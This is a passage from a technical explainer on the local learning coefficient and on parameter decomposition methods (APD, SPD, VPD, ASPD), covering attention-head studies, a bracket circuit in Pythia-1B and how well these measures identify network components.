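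Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, defined both restrictions. They needed only small changes to the estimator, perturbing the component's weights alone with SGLD and computing the loss on the chosen data. They tracked the estimates throughout the training of a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs.

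To identify what each head does independently of the coefficient, the researchers replaced the head's output with its average and picked out, from 100,000 text samples, the 1,000 predictions that worsened most. A program sorted these predictions by the pattern they completed, and the researchers checked the results by hand. Two heads in the second layer are induction heads, which continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, predicting B after "A B … A". Two heads in the first layer attend to the previous token, which induction requires, and one attends to the current token. The other 11 are multigram heads, which complete common sequences such as "years ago" or pairs of brackets.

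The heads' estimates followed similar curves early in training and then diverged. A clustering algorithm given only these curves sorted the heads into groups that matched their types. In the second layer, heads that had memorised more sequences ended with higher estimates, while the induction heads and a head that matches brackets ended with lower ones. We would expect this if the coefficient reflects description length, because a copying rule is shorter than a list of phrases.

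This test is small, covering only 16 heads, and 11 of them belong to a type that is partly a leftover category. Wang and colleagues also say they could not have grouped the heads confidently without seeing the whole curves. Their nβ was about as low as in the Pythia estimates, so the values are probably closer to soft counts than to λ.

The two induction heads ended training with nearly identical estimates on general text, but one had a clearly higher estimate when the data was restricted to code. If that head had specialised in code, removing it should mainly worsen predictions that involve code-like text. The predictions that worsened most did contain more punctuation and special characters than those that depended on the other induction head.

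Total curvature, measured head by head, only partly separated the types. It placed one induction head close to the second-layer multigram heads, and its curves were noisier. So in this model, the estimated LLC seems to carry some information that total curvature does not.

### Why the coefficients of parts may not add up

If each component had its own coefficient and these added up to the network's, we could divide the network's complexity among its components. By a rule of Watanabe's, the coefficients do add when the components are uncoupled, meaning that the loss is a sum K₁(u) + K₂(v), where u and v are the weights of two components. The rule holds because the average of e^(−τK) over all weight settings shrinks like τ^(−λ) as τ grows, where λ is the coefficient. For a sum of losses, this average is the product of the averages for each loss, so the exponents add.

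Ji and colleagues use the loss (u + v)² as an example of two parts that affect the same output. If v stays at 0, the loss is u², which is below ε on an interval of length 2√ε, so the coefficient λ for u alone is 1/2. By symmetry, the coefficient for v alone is also 1/2. When both vary between −1 and 1, the loss is below ε on a diagonal strip of area 4√ε − ε, so the joint coefficient is 1/2, half the sum of the separate coefficients. Raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the output unchanged, which we can't see by varying only one of them.

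The joint coefficient can also exceed the sum of the separate coefficients. This happens in a network with output a + b − ab and trained values a = b = 1. Setting either parameter to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero reduces it to 0, so each parameter is a backup for the other. With u = a − 1 and v = b − 1, the squared error is u²v². Varying one parameter alone leaves the loss at zero, so each separate coefficient is 0, while the joint coefficient is 1/2. Researchers who removed or perturbed one parameter at a time would conclude that neither matters.

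The coefficients of two parts can add up exactly to the joint coefficient even when the parts are coupled. The loss u² + uv + v² couples u and v through the uv term, but it rises in every direction from its minimum, so its joint coefficient is 1, the sum of 1/2 for u and 1/2 for v. A joint coefficient below the sum indicates that the parts share a constraint, but equality doesn't show that they are independent.

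The soft count is more sensitive to coupling. For quadratic losses, Ji and colleagues prove that the joint count is at most the sum of the separate counts, with equality only if the parts are uncoupled. But how far the joint count falls below the sum depends heavily on the sampling settings. For (u + v)², the gap is 2% of the sum at τr² = 0.01, 14% at 0.1 and 50% at 100, although the two parameters are perfectly interchangeable at every setting. The gap is small when τr² is small because the soft count is then nearly proportional to total curvature, and the total curvature of the whole is always the sum of the parts' total curvatures.

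### How components respond to a change in the data

Comparing estimates on text and on code requires choosing the two kinds of data first. Garrett Baker and colleagues introduced susceptibilities, which avoid this choice by measuring how each component responds to one token at a time. Snikkers and colleagues applied susceptibilities to Turing machines.

*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) starts from the average excess loss used to estimate a component's LLC. If the data contained slightly more of a particular token in a particular context, the sampler would more often draw settings that predict that token well, and the average would change. The susceptibility is the rate of that change. It can be estimated without sampling again, because it equals minus the covariance, over the original draws, between the component's excess loss and the loss on that token relative to the average loss.

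Doing this for many tokens and every head gives a matrix with one row per token in context and one column per head. A singular value decomposition then finds weighted combinations of heads that respond together to weighted combinations of tokens. Wang and Murfet report that Baker and colleagues applied this to a three-million-parameter attention-only transformer, and that the second combination linked induction patterns in the text to the heads of the induction circuit.

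Wang and Murfet tested that link by reweighting the training data. The circuit formed sooner when they gave more weight to the tokens most strongly associated with it, and later or not at all when they gave those tokens less weight. This is better evidence than a match between two descriptions of a finished network, because the susceptibilities predicted the effect of a change in the training data.

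A larger study, *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026), computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context in Pythia-14M and grouped tokens that the heads responded to similarly. It found 510 interpretable clusters, such as words that start a sentence, the exponent 2, and "thus" and "therefore". The same symbol can appear in several clusters, so full stops that end sentences are grouped separately from decimal points. The clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

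About half the clusters match features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. The autoencoders came from a different model, Pythia-70M, so a match mainly shows that both methods detect the same patterns in text. The clusters are groups of tokens and do not by themselves identify the weights that handle each pattern.

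### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues ran a more demanding test in Pythia-1B, with the same bracket task they used to study SGLD. The strings had four types of bracket and up to 16 levels of nesting. The model's 144 components are the eight heads and one MLP in each of its 16 layers. At the end of training, the model gave the correct closing bracket at 59.5% of the scored positions. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually also legal there.

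They identified the circuit by intervention, without using any measure of the loss landscape. They set the output of each component to zero, and then restored components to a disabled model until it recovered 80% of its normal preference for the correct bracket. They used further tests to assign roles to 26 components. Nine encode the current token, eight track the open brackets, five determine which type of bracket must close next, one converts that type into a closing bracket, and three adjust the final prediction.

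To check the second of these roles, they took the outputs of the eight tracking components and removed 24 directions that encode the open brackets. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. When they removed 24 random directions instead, accuracy stayed between 58.4% and 62.6%.

At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues ranked all 144 components by estimated LLC and by how much the model's predictions changed when they set the component's output to zero. The rank correlation between the two was 0.64, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.80 among the 16 MLPs and 0.51 among the 128 heads.

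This agreement is little evidence about the coefficient in particular, because total curvature ranks the components in almost the same order as these estimates. The agreement also depends on the units for the weights. The correlation was 0.86 when the noise had the same absolute size for every weight, instead of being proportional to the typical weight in each matrix.

### Changes during training

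A measure that identifies a component's role should change when that role changes. Ji and colleagues therefore compared changes between neighbouring checkpoints. They used 148 of the 154 available checkpoints and corrected for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The table gives the median correlation with the effect of setting a component's output to zero.

| Measure | Own effect, all 144 components | Own effect, 26 in the circuit | Own effect, other 118 | Median effect of all components | Effect of a random other component |
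|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total curvature | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Soft count at τr² = 10⁶ | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Curvature when scaling the output | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

A component's total curvature has a correlation of 0.51 with that component's own effect, but it correlates almost as well with the median effect of all components. Much of the agreement therefore comes from a trend shared across the whole model. Some of it is specific to individual components, since for 82% of them, pairing curvature and effect from the same component gave a higher correlation than a typical mismatched pairing.

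The soft count in the second row, which Ji and colleagues call the large-temperature count, is much more specific to its component, but it nearly fails for the 26 components whose roles are known. Their explanation is that these components grow more important along directions the data already constrain. This growth barely changes the count because a direction well above the cutoff adds about 1/2 however steep it is. For example, if the output is sθ and the trained value of θ is 1, setting θ to zero changes the output by s, but λ is 1/2 for every positive s.

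For the third measure, Ji and colleagues multiplied a component's whole output by a number close to 1 and measured how sharply the predictions changed. Setting the output to zero is the same intervention at full strength, so a close match between their effects is unsurprising. Once they took this measure into account, the correlation for total curvature fell from 0.51 to 0.07. So scaling a component's output is a more informative test of how much the network depends on it than perturbing all its weights.

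A component's total curvature also depends on the rest of the network. Ji and colleagues combined weights from neighbouring checkpoints to find out which weights had changed the curvature. They attributed 44% of the change to weights that process the component's output, 35% to weights that produce its input, and 21% to its own weights. Late in training, curvature rose even though changes to the components' own weights alone would have lowered it. A rising estimate for a head is therefore not enough to show that the head itself has learned something.

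### Eight heads that share a job

The eight heads in the first layer can replace one another for part of training, so we can use them to test additivity. The table compares their estimated LLCs with how much the network's preference for the correct bracket fell when Ji and colleagues set the heads' outputs to zero.

| Training step | Joint estimate | Sum of eight estimates | Shortfall | Loss when removing all eight | Sum of losses when removing each |
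|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.7% | 1.38 | −0.08 |
| 32,000 | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.1% | 2.80 | 0.08 |
| 143,000 | 3.90 | 4.14 | 5.8% | 1.56 | 1.33 |

At step 32,000, removing any one head does little damage, but removing all eight does a great deal. By the end of training, the damage from removing each head separately adds up to most of the damage from removing all eight, so the heads have become much less interchangeable. The shortfall, by contrast, increases. It is within sampling error at the first two checkpoints and becomes clear only at the last.

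Ji and colleagues present the final shortfall of 5.8% as a confirmation of their inequality. It shows that the heads share some constraints, but it is a poor measure of redundancy. At these settings, the soft count is close to total curvature, which leaves little room for a shortfall. The relative shortfall also grows roughly in proportion to curvature. The sum of the estimates more than doubled between steps 32,000 and 143,000, and a uniform rise of that size would by itself increase a shortfall of 2.1% to about 4.7%.

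The separate measurements also do not predict how the heads' joint effect changes during training. Changes in the sum of the eight total curvatures had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the sum of the effects of removing each head alone, but only 0.03 with changes in the effect of removing all eight together.

Ji and colleagues found a weak positive result for pairs of components. They measured how much scaling one component's output changed the network's response to scaling the other's. They then compared this with the part of the effect of removing both components that was not explained by curvature or by the effects of removing each one separately. The median correlation was about 0.15 for 43 pairs from the circuit and about 0.05 for 43 control pairs.

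### Brackets in ordinary text

At the final checkpoint, the rank correlation was only 0.16 for brackets in natural text, compared with 0.64 for the artificial strings. Among attention heads alone, the correlation on natural text was −0.18. The natural-text sample had only 177 scored positions, compared with 5,493 for the artificial strings, and the researchers had not identified the circuit on natural text.

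A noisy sample may not be the whole explanation, because each ranking carried over moderately well from artificial strings to natural text, with correlations of 0.61 for the estimated LLCs and 0.67 for the effects of removal. The units mattered here too. With noise of the same absolute size for every weight, the agreement on natural text was 0.56. We would need more text and a reason to prefer one set of units to tell whether the relation holds outside the artificial task.

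### Finding parts or scoring them

In all these studies, researchers chose the parts before estimating anything. They varied the weights of one head or one MLP because the architecture already divides the network into those units. The estimates can still suggest which units to study together. Ji and colleagues ranked 144 components by their SGLD estimates and found all eight first-layer heads in the top 23, even though the sampler had moved the weights far from their trained values. But they used the final checkpoint for this ranking, and removing the heads one at a time at that checkpoint would also have shown that they mattered.

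Wang and colleagues give a better example of discovery. To measure how much each head encoded about simple word sequences, they estimated its coefficient on text predictions from a one-layer transformer. Partway through training, the estimates fell for the multigram heads in the first layer and rose for those in the second. This suggested that the first-layer heads were switching from encoding simple sequences to supporting the second layer. They then blocked the signal from those first-layer heads to the bracket-matching head in the second layer. This worsened predictions of nested brackets from about the point in training when the estimates suggested the switch. The coefficient led them to a connection they had not known about, but they needed the blocking experiment to confirm it.

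Searching for such groups by additivity alone would be impractical, because Pythia-1B has 10,296 pairs of components and nearly four trillion groups of eight. A search over groups of heads would also miss any part that is not made of whole heads. For instance, the directions that track open brackets are spread across the outputs of five MLPs and three heads, and each of these outputs also carries other information.

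Ji and colleagues had to identify a smaller part of the network before they could connect weight perturbations to it. They perturbed the weights of a head in layer 14 and kept only the change in its output along three directions that encode the choice of closing bracket. This reproduced 67% of the effect on the model's predictions, compared with 3% to 4% for random sets of 94 directions. The three directions came from the model's output weights for the four closing brackets, not from the coefficient. So far, researchers have mainly used the coefficient to score parts they had already chosen. A method that finds parts on its own would also have to select the directions that make them up.

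## Can description length guide the decomposition of a network's weights?

Researchers have looked for a network's parts in two ways that involve description length. In 2024, they drew on singular learning theory and tried to rewrite networks without their redundant parameters, hoping that what remained would separate into clear pieces. Since 2025, they have started from the minimum description length principle and trained sets of weight components so that each input needs as few of them as possible, but none of these later methods minimises λ.

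### Where the freedom comes from

Bushnaq and colleagues, who proposed the behavioural loss and the effective parameter count, argue that redundant parameters hide a network's structure. They describe three sources of redundancy on the training data: linearly dependent activations, linearly dependent gradients, and ReLUs that fire on the same inputs.

Activations and gradients matter because a small change to the weight from neuron j to neuron i changes the output in proportion to the activation of j times a gradient, the rate at which the output changes with i's input. The Hessian of the behavioural loss is an average of products of these terms. If a layer's activations satisfy the same linear relation on every input, some weight changes cancel out. That is why the layer discussed earlier, whose 100 neurons spanned only 60 dimensions, had 4,000 free parameters.

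Gradients can be dependent too. Suppose ten directions in the input to a layer of 100 neurons never affect the final output. If the previous layer also has 100 neurons, the Hessian has at least 1,000 zero eigenvalues. Some of the corresponding directions may not be free, because higher-order terms can still make the loss rise.

ReLUs that are on for exactly the same inputs act together as a linear layer, so we can mix their incoming weights and undo the mixing in their outgoing weights. This gives a block of k such neurons as many as k² free parameters, compared with only k from rescaling each neuron separately. For example, 100 neurons have 100 free parameters of this kind if they all fire on different inputs, but up to 1,000 if they form ten blocks of ten. Attention heads with identical attention patterns have a similar freedom.

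Exact relations like these are unlikely in a trained network, so Bushnaq and colleagues also count approximate ones, as long as breaking them changes the loss by less than the tolerance ε.

Removing redundancy can also make a network's connections sparser. In the layer with 60 independent activations, we can often express 40 of the neurons in terms of the other 60 and set all 4,000 outgoing weights of those 40 neurons to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues prove a general version for ReLU networks. For each free direction due to dependent activations or synchronised neurons, not counting ordinary rescaling, we can choose coordinates in which at least one more pair of directions in neighbouring layers doesn't interact.

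### Why modules might lower the coefficient

Bushnaq and colleagues also give a heuristic argument that modular networks are more degenerate. When two modules don't interact, a free direction in one stays free however the other's parameters change. Interaction can make their free directions interfere, as in the earlier loss w₁²w₂², where either parameter can vary alone from the origin but not both at once.

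Now suppose one module influences another through a few variables. A change inside the first module is certain not to disturb the second only if it leaves all those variables unchanged. Each variable is an extra constraint, and a weak connection constrains less than a strong one. If a connection has weight w, they estimate that it removes a fraction

1 − 2 · log w / log ε

of the freedom that a connection of weight 1 would remove. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the fraction is 2/3 for a weight of 0.1, 1/3 for 0.01 and zero for 0.001. Two connections of weight 0.01 therefore cost as much freedom as one of weight 0.1. This suggests a way to find modules, which is to divide the network so that the summed logarithms of the connections between groups, measured relative to √ε, are as small as possible.

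The argument assumes that other things are equal, and Bushnaq and colleagues point out several gaps in it. They keep the weights between modules fixed, so they don't count any freedom that comes from varying those weights. Non-modular solutions might also be far more common, or modular ones might not reach a low loss.

Interactions between parameters can add free directions as well as remove them. In the loss (u + v)² from the previous section, u and v can change by opposite amounts without changing the loss, a free direction that neither parameter has alone. The modularity argument counts only the free directions within each module, so it leaves out those created by interactions between modules. A low coefficient is therefore weak evidence that a network is modular.

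### The Interaction Basis

Bushnaq and colleagues describe each layer in new coordinates, called the Interaction Basis, to remove the redundancy in activations and gradients. They rotate the activations to their principal components, drop directions that hardly vary, and rescale the others to equal variance. Then they rotate again to align the directions with their effects on the output, and drop any that have no effect. If a layer's activations span 60 dimensions and 20 of these don't affect the output, the new basis has 40 directions.

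The derivation treats activations and gradients as independent of each other and across layers, and it ignores synchronised ReLUs. In a purely linear network, each direction in the local version of the basis, which uses effects on the next layer, provably interacts with at most one direction in that layer. For nonlinear networks, the question is whether the basis at least makes the interactions sparser.

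Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested the local version because it requires less computation. They compared it with principal component analysis (PCA), which is based only on how activations vary. To measure sparsity, they estimated the strength of every interaction between neighbouring layers and removed as many of the weakest as they could without reducing performance much.

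The results were mixed on five transformers trained to add modulo 113. PCA gave about 14 directions in the middle layer that didn't matter to the output, compared with three for the new basis. Interactions across the attention layer were sparser in the new basis for all five networks, but those across the MLP were sparser for only three. These networks add using periodic functions, so the researchers also counted directions that mostly followed a single frequency. The new basis had 74 such directions and PCA had 68, but if one network is excluded, PCA is slightly ahead, 63 to 61.

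The method did better on small image classifiers. Interactions were sparser in every layer of all five networks, and in the one shown in detail, 25 interactions between each pair of layers were enough to preserve accuracy. One direction per layer distinguished animals from vehicles almost as well as the whole network did, while PCA spread this distinction over several directions. Setting the value along that direction to its average for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. Because this intervention gives the network part of the answer, the gain shows that the network uses the direction, but not that it had been using it improperly.

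The approach largely failed on language models. In GPT-2 small, the researchers could remove 80% to 95% of interactions in either basis before the loss rose by 0.1 nats, and the new basis was only slightly sparser. Its first four directions encoded a token's position, and most of the others had no clear meaning. The researchers found no evidence of modules. In the much smaller TinyStories-1M, the attention and MLP interactions were consistently sparser than with PCA, but not by enough to make a qualitative difference to interpretation.

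They suspect the mistake was assuming that a layer has no more features than dimensions. A network can store more features than that by letting their directions overlap, as long as few are present at once. Researchers call this superposition. The layers of GPT-2 small pass along a vector with 768 dimensions, so any basis for it has at most 768 directions. If the model uses thousands of features, removing unused directions will not separate them.

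### Short descriptions as a training objective

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) avoids this limit by dividing up the weights instead of the activations. Its method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), writes a network's weights as a sum of components. Each component has a value for every weight in the network, so it can span several neurons or layers.

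They ask for three properties. Faithfulness means the components add up to the original weights. Minimality means the network needs few components for any one input. Simplicity means the ranks of each component's weight matrices add up to a small number. A rank-one matrix responds to only one direction in its input, and its output always lies along a single direction.

During training, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output for a given input. It then runs the network with only the most important components and adjusts them to reproduce the original output. Two further penalties push the components to sum to the original weights and to have low rank.

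A few components can match the network's output on each task and still reveal nothing about the network. For example, someone could take several unrelated networks that each perform one task well, then add a last component that makes all the components sum to the original weights. One component would then suffice for each task. Braun and colleagues therefore also want the output to stay the same when they remove the unused components partially or in any combination, a requirement APD only approximates.

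The description length comes from listing which components matter for an input and by how much. With C components and α bits of precision per number, sending all the numbers takes Cα bits if every component has rank one. If few components are active, it's shorter to send only those, at log₂ C bits each for the index. A component of rank r needs α bits for each rank, so the total for input x is

L(x) = Σ over active components of (log₂ C + α · r).

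Suppose a network has 100 rank-one components, three of which are active on each input, and α = 8. Identifying one component by its index takes log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits.

| Description of one input | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 components, active or not | 100 × 8 | 800 |
| The three active components | 3 × (6.64 + 8) | 44 |
| The same three, with two merged into a rank-two component | 2 × 6.64 + 3 × 8 | 37 |
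| The whole network as one component of rank 100 | 0 + 100 × 8 | 800 |

Merging two components saves an index whenever the network uses both, but adds eight bits whenever it uses only one. In this example, merging shortens the description if both are active on more than about 55% of the inputs that use either. With α = 16, the threshold rises to 71%. At α = 0, everything merges into one component, and for very large α every component has rank one. The number of components therefore depends on α, which the researcher chooses.

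This count also assumes that the receiver already has the components. In the two-part code from earlier sections, the first part specifies the network, and λ describes that part. APD's formula omits it and counts only the bits needed to identify which components of a known network are active.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy models whose mechanisms they knew. One stored 40 features in ten dimensions. APD recovered a component for all 40, whereas singular value decomposition of the weight matrix gives at most ten components. The components' directions were almost exactly right, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996, but their magnitudes were about 6% too small. Another network computed 100 functions with 50 neurons. APD found a component for each function, though some components also computed part of a second function. Such errors were more common when the 50 neurons were spread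 over two layers.

APD needed too many computing resources and was too sensitive to its settings to be used on realistic models. Each component has as many parameters as the whole network, so memory use could grow with the square of the network's size. The researcher also has to guess how many components should be active.

### From toy models to a language model

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, dealt with these problems by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. If a matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, each piece takes 2,000 numbers to describe, while the full matrix takes a million. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, so the method still allows for superposition.

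They also replaced the gradient estimates with a small network that learns to predict the importance g, from 0 to 1, of each subcomponent for each input. Training multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and requires the output to stay the same. The subcomponent is therefore unchanged when g is 1, but may be fully present, partly present or absent when g is 0. A penalty on g pushes the predictions down, so only subcomponents needed to preserve the output should keep a high value, and nobody has to choose the number of active ones in advance.

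Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) recovered the known mechanisms in the APD toy models and in two harder ones where APD struggled. Subcomponents that work together must still be grouped into larger components, and the tradeoff between indices and ranks in APD's formula returns at that stage.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended SPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Random scaling rarely produces the most damaging combination of removals, so their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for damaging combinations during training. They added a penalty on how often each subcomponent is important, because a single rank-one subcomponent can perform two unrelated functions.

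They split the model's 24 weight matrices, excluding the embeddings, into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 remained in use after training, and an average of 205 were active at each token. With α = 8, APD's formula gives about 4,400 bits per token to list the active subcomponents, compared with 80,000 bits to list all those in use.

The table shows how well the subcomponents reproduce the model. The last column gives the share of the original training compute the model had used when it reached the same loss.

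| Subcomponents kept | Loss (nats per token) | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones scaled down at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Removing all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents raises the loss from 2.72 to 2.94, so they still matter somewhat. Removing a combination chosen to do harm is much worse. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 nats after 20 steps of searching for such a combination, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such attacks isn't necessarily desirable, but the decomposition is clearly far from the ideal in which any combination of unimportant subcomponents can be removed without harm.

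They also compared VPD with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using only a few active units from a large set. When they replaced all four MLP layers, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did for the same number of active units or parameters. Part of this advantage comes from training, because VPD is trained to reproduce the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's activations. When both methods had the same objective, VPD no longer did better in every comparison, although it was less prone to overfitting that objective. The researchers also used what they had learned about the subcomponents to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

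### Components tied to activations

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) uses a different method to decompose larger models, called activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). It links each rank-one weight component to one feature of the model's activations, so that the component is active exactly when the feature is. ASPD trains the components to reproduce the output of a single weight matrix, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through the rest of the network.

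They decomposed one matrix each in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, using 24,576 components for GPT-2 small and 36,864 for each of the others, with an average of 32 active at a time. To test whether components had a clear meaning, they asked a language model to pick the odd one out from four examples that activated a component and one that didn't belong. For Gemma, it chose correctly 62% of the time with ASPD and 20% of the time with VPD, which is no better than chance. VPD's components were also much more redundant, with an average overlap of 0.44 between the tokens that activated two components, against 0.03 for ASPD.

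This comparison shows that VPD can do badly on one matrix of a larger model, but it doesn't test VPD on the task its developers designed it for, which is decomposing all the matrices of a small model together. In ASPD, Cao and colleagues also leave out VPD's losses that make the components sum to the original matrix and keep the output stable when components are removed independently, because these had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. ASPD's components therefore only need to match the matrix on activations that occur in practice, so a decomposition can score well on interpretability while describing the weights less faithfully.

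### One coefficient for all inputs

λ measures freedom over the whole data distribution, while parameter decomposition looks for weights that are unnecessary on particular inputs. Suppose a network has 100 weights, and each multiplies one input number to give one output number. If only three input numbers are non-zero at a time, the network uses three weights on any given input. Over the whole dataset, changing any of the 100 weights changes some output, so the behavioural loss has λ = 50. On a single input, only three weights matter, and the coefficient is 3/2.

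If all 100 input numbers were always non-zero, λ would still be 50, but every input would need all 100 weights. Under APD's formula with α = 8, the description of one input would grow from 44 bits to at least 800. The decomposition methods exploit this kind of sparsity in the inputs, which doesn't affect λ.

Braun and colleagues draw the same distinction. Wang and colleagues studied attention heads using the coefficient restricted to one kind of data. This restricted coefficient comes closer to what APD measures, but it requires choosing the data first, whereas APD learns which inputs need which components.

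Removing a component can also move the weights a long way, whereas λ describes what happens when we move them slightly. In the earlier example of two parameters that back each other up, each has a coefficient of 0 on its own, yet removing both destroys the output.

Shorter descriptions of each input don't imply a shorter description of the network. In the 67-million-parameter model, a subcomponent of an attention matrix has 1,535 independent numbers and one of an MLP matrix has 3,839, so the roughly 10,000 subcomponents in use contain between 15 and 38 million numbers. The matrices they came from contain about 28 million weights. Sending the network as subcomponents could therefore take more numbers than sending the original weights.

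### What the coefficient might decide

If the effective-parameter conjecture is right, 2λ for the behavioural loss limits how many numbers a non-redundant set of components should contain. It doesn't determine how those numbers are divided among components, so it doesn't tell us how many components to look for.

λ for the whole network is a property of its weights and data, so it can't rank two decompositions of the same weights. For example, we can split the weight matrix of the toy model with 40 features in ten dimensions into 40 columns of ten numbers or ten rows of 40. Either way, the pieces are rank-one matrices that sum to the full matrix and contain 400 numbers in total. Rotating the ten hidden dimensions doesn't change the output, which removes 45 degrees of freedom, so the matrix's effective parameter count is at most 355 for either split. The columns are the better choice because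 an input with one active feature uses only one column but usually all ten rows.

As a stopping rule, 2λ could at most show when a set of components contains more numbers than it should, and only if its absolute value were reliable. An estimate of 300, the order of magnitude reported for Pythia models, gives an effective parameter count of 600, which is less than half the size of a single attention subcomponent in the VPD model. The estimate for Pythia-1B's components also kept growing as the tolerance shrank, so there may be no natural value at which to stop.

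Measuring individual components is a more plausible use of the coefficient. APD's rank penalty scores a mechanism as more complex if it is spread over several layers, even when it computes the same thing. Braun and colleagues speculate that a version of the coefficient restricted to selected weights could measure simplicity regardless of how a mechanism is spread across layers. This makes sense in principle, since λ doesn't change under smooth, invertible changes of coordinates. But as the previous section showed, the coefficients of interacting parts don't simply sum to the coefficient of the whole, so a score based on their sum could favor decompositions that split a mechanism into redundant pieces.

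Researchers could test whether the local learning coefficient, λ, is a useful measure of simplicity by estimating it for each known mechanism in the two toy networks that compute 100 functions. One network has 50 neurons in a single layer, and the other has 25 in each of two layers. If both compute a function equally well, a useful measure should give similar values for it in each network, while total rank should differ. The measure should also score the true mechanisms better than deliberately wrong decompositions with the same reconstruction error and number of active components. If total curvature met these criteria equally well, there would be little reason to estimate λ.

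The true mechanisms of a language model are unknown, so a test would need other evidence. Researchers could train several decompositions with equal reconstruction loss and equal numbers of active components. They could then rank the decompositions by the coefficients of their parts and check whether the ranking predicts how well each one withstands new harmful removals or guides edits to the model.

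In the 2025 survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee Sharkey and many colleagues, including Bushnaq and Murfet, judged that theories of this kind had not yet given interpretability usable objects. Parameter decomposition has since produced objects that researchers can inspect and edit in a small language model. But it found them using a count of the parts active on each input rather than λ, so they don't yet overturn that judgement for λ.
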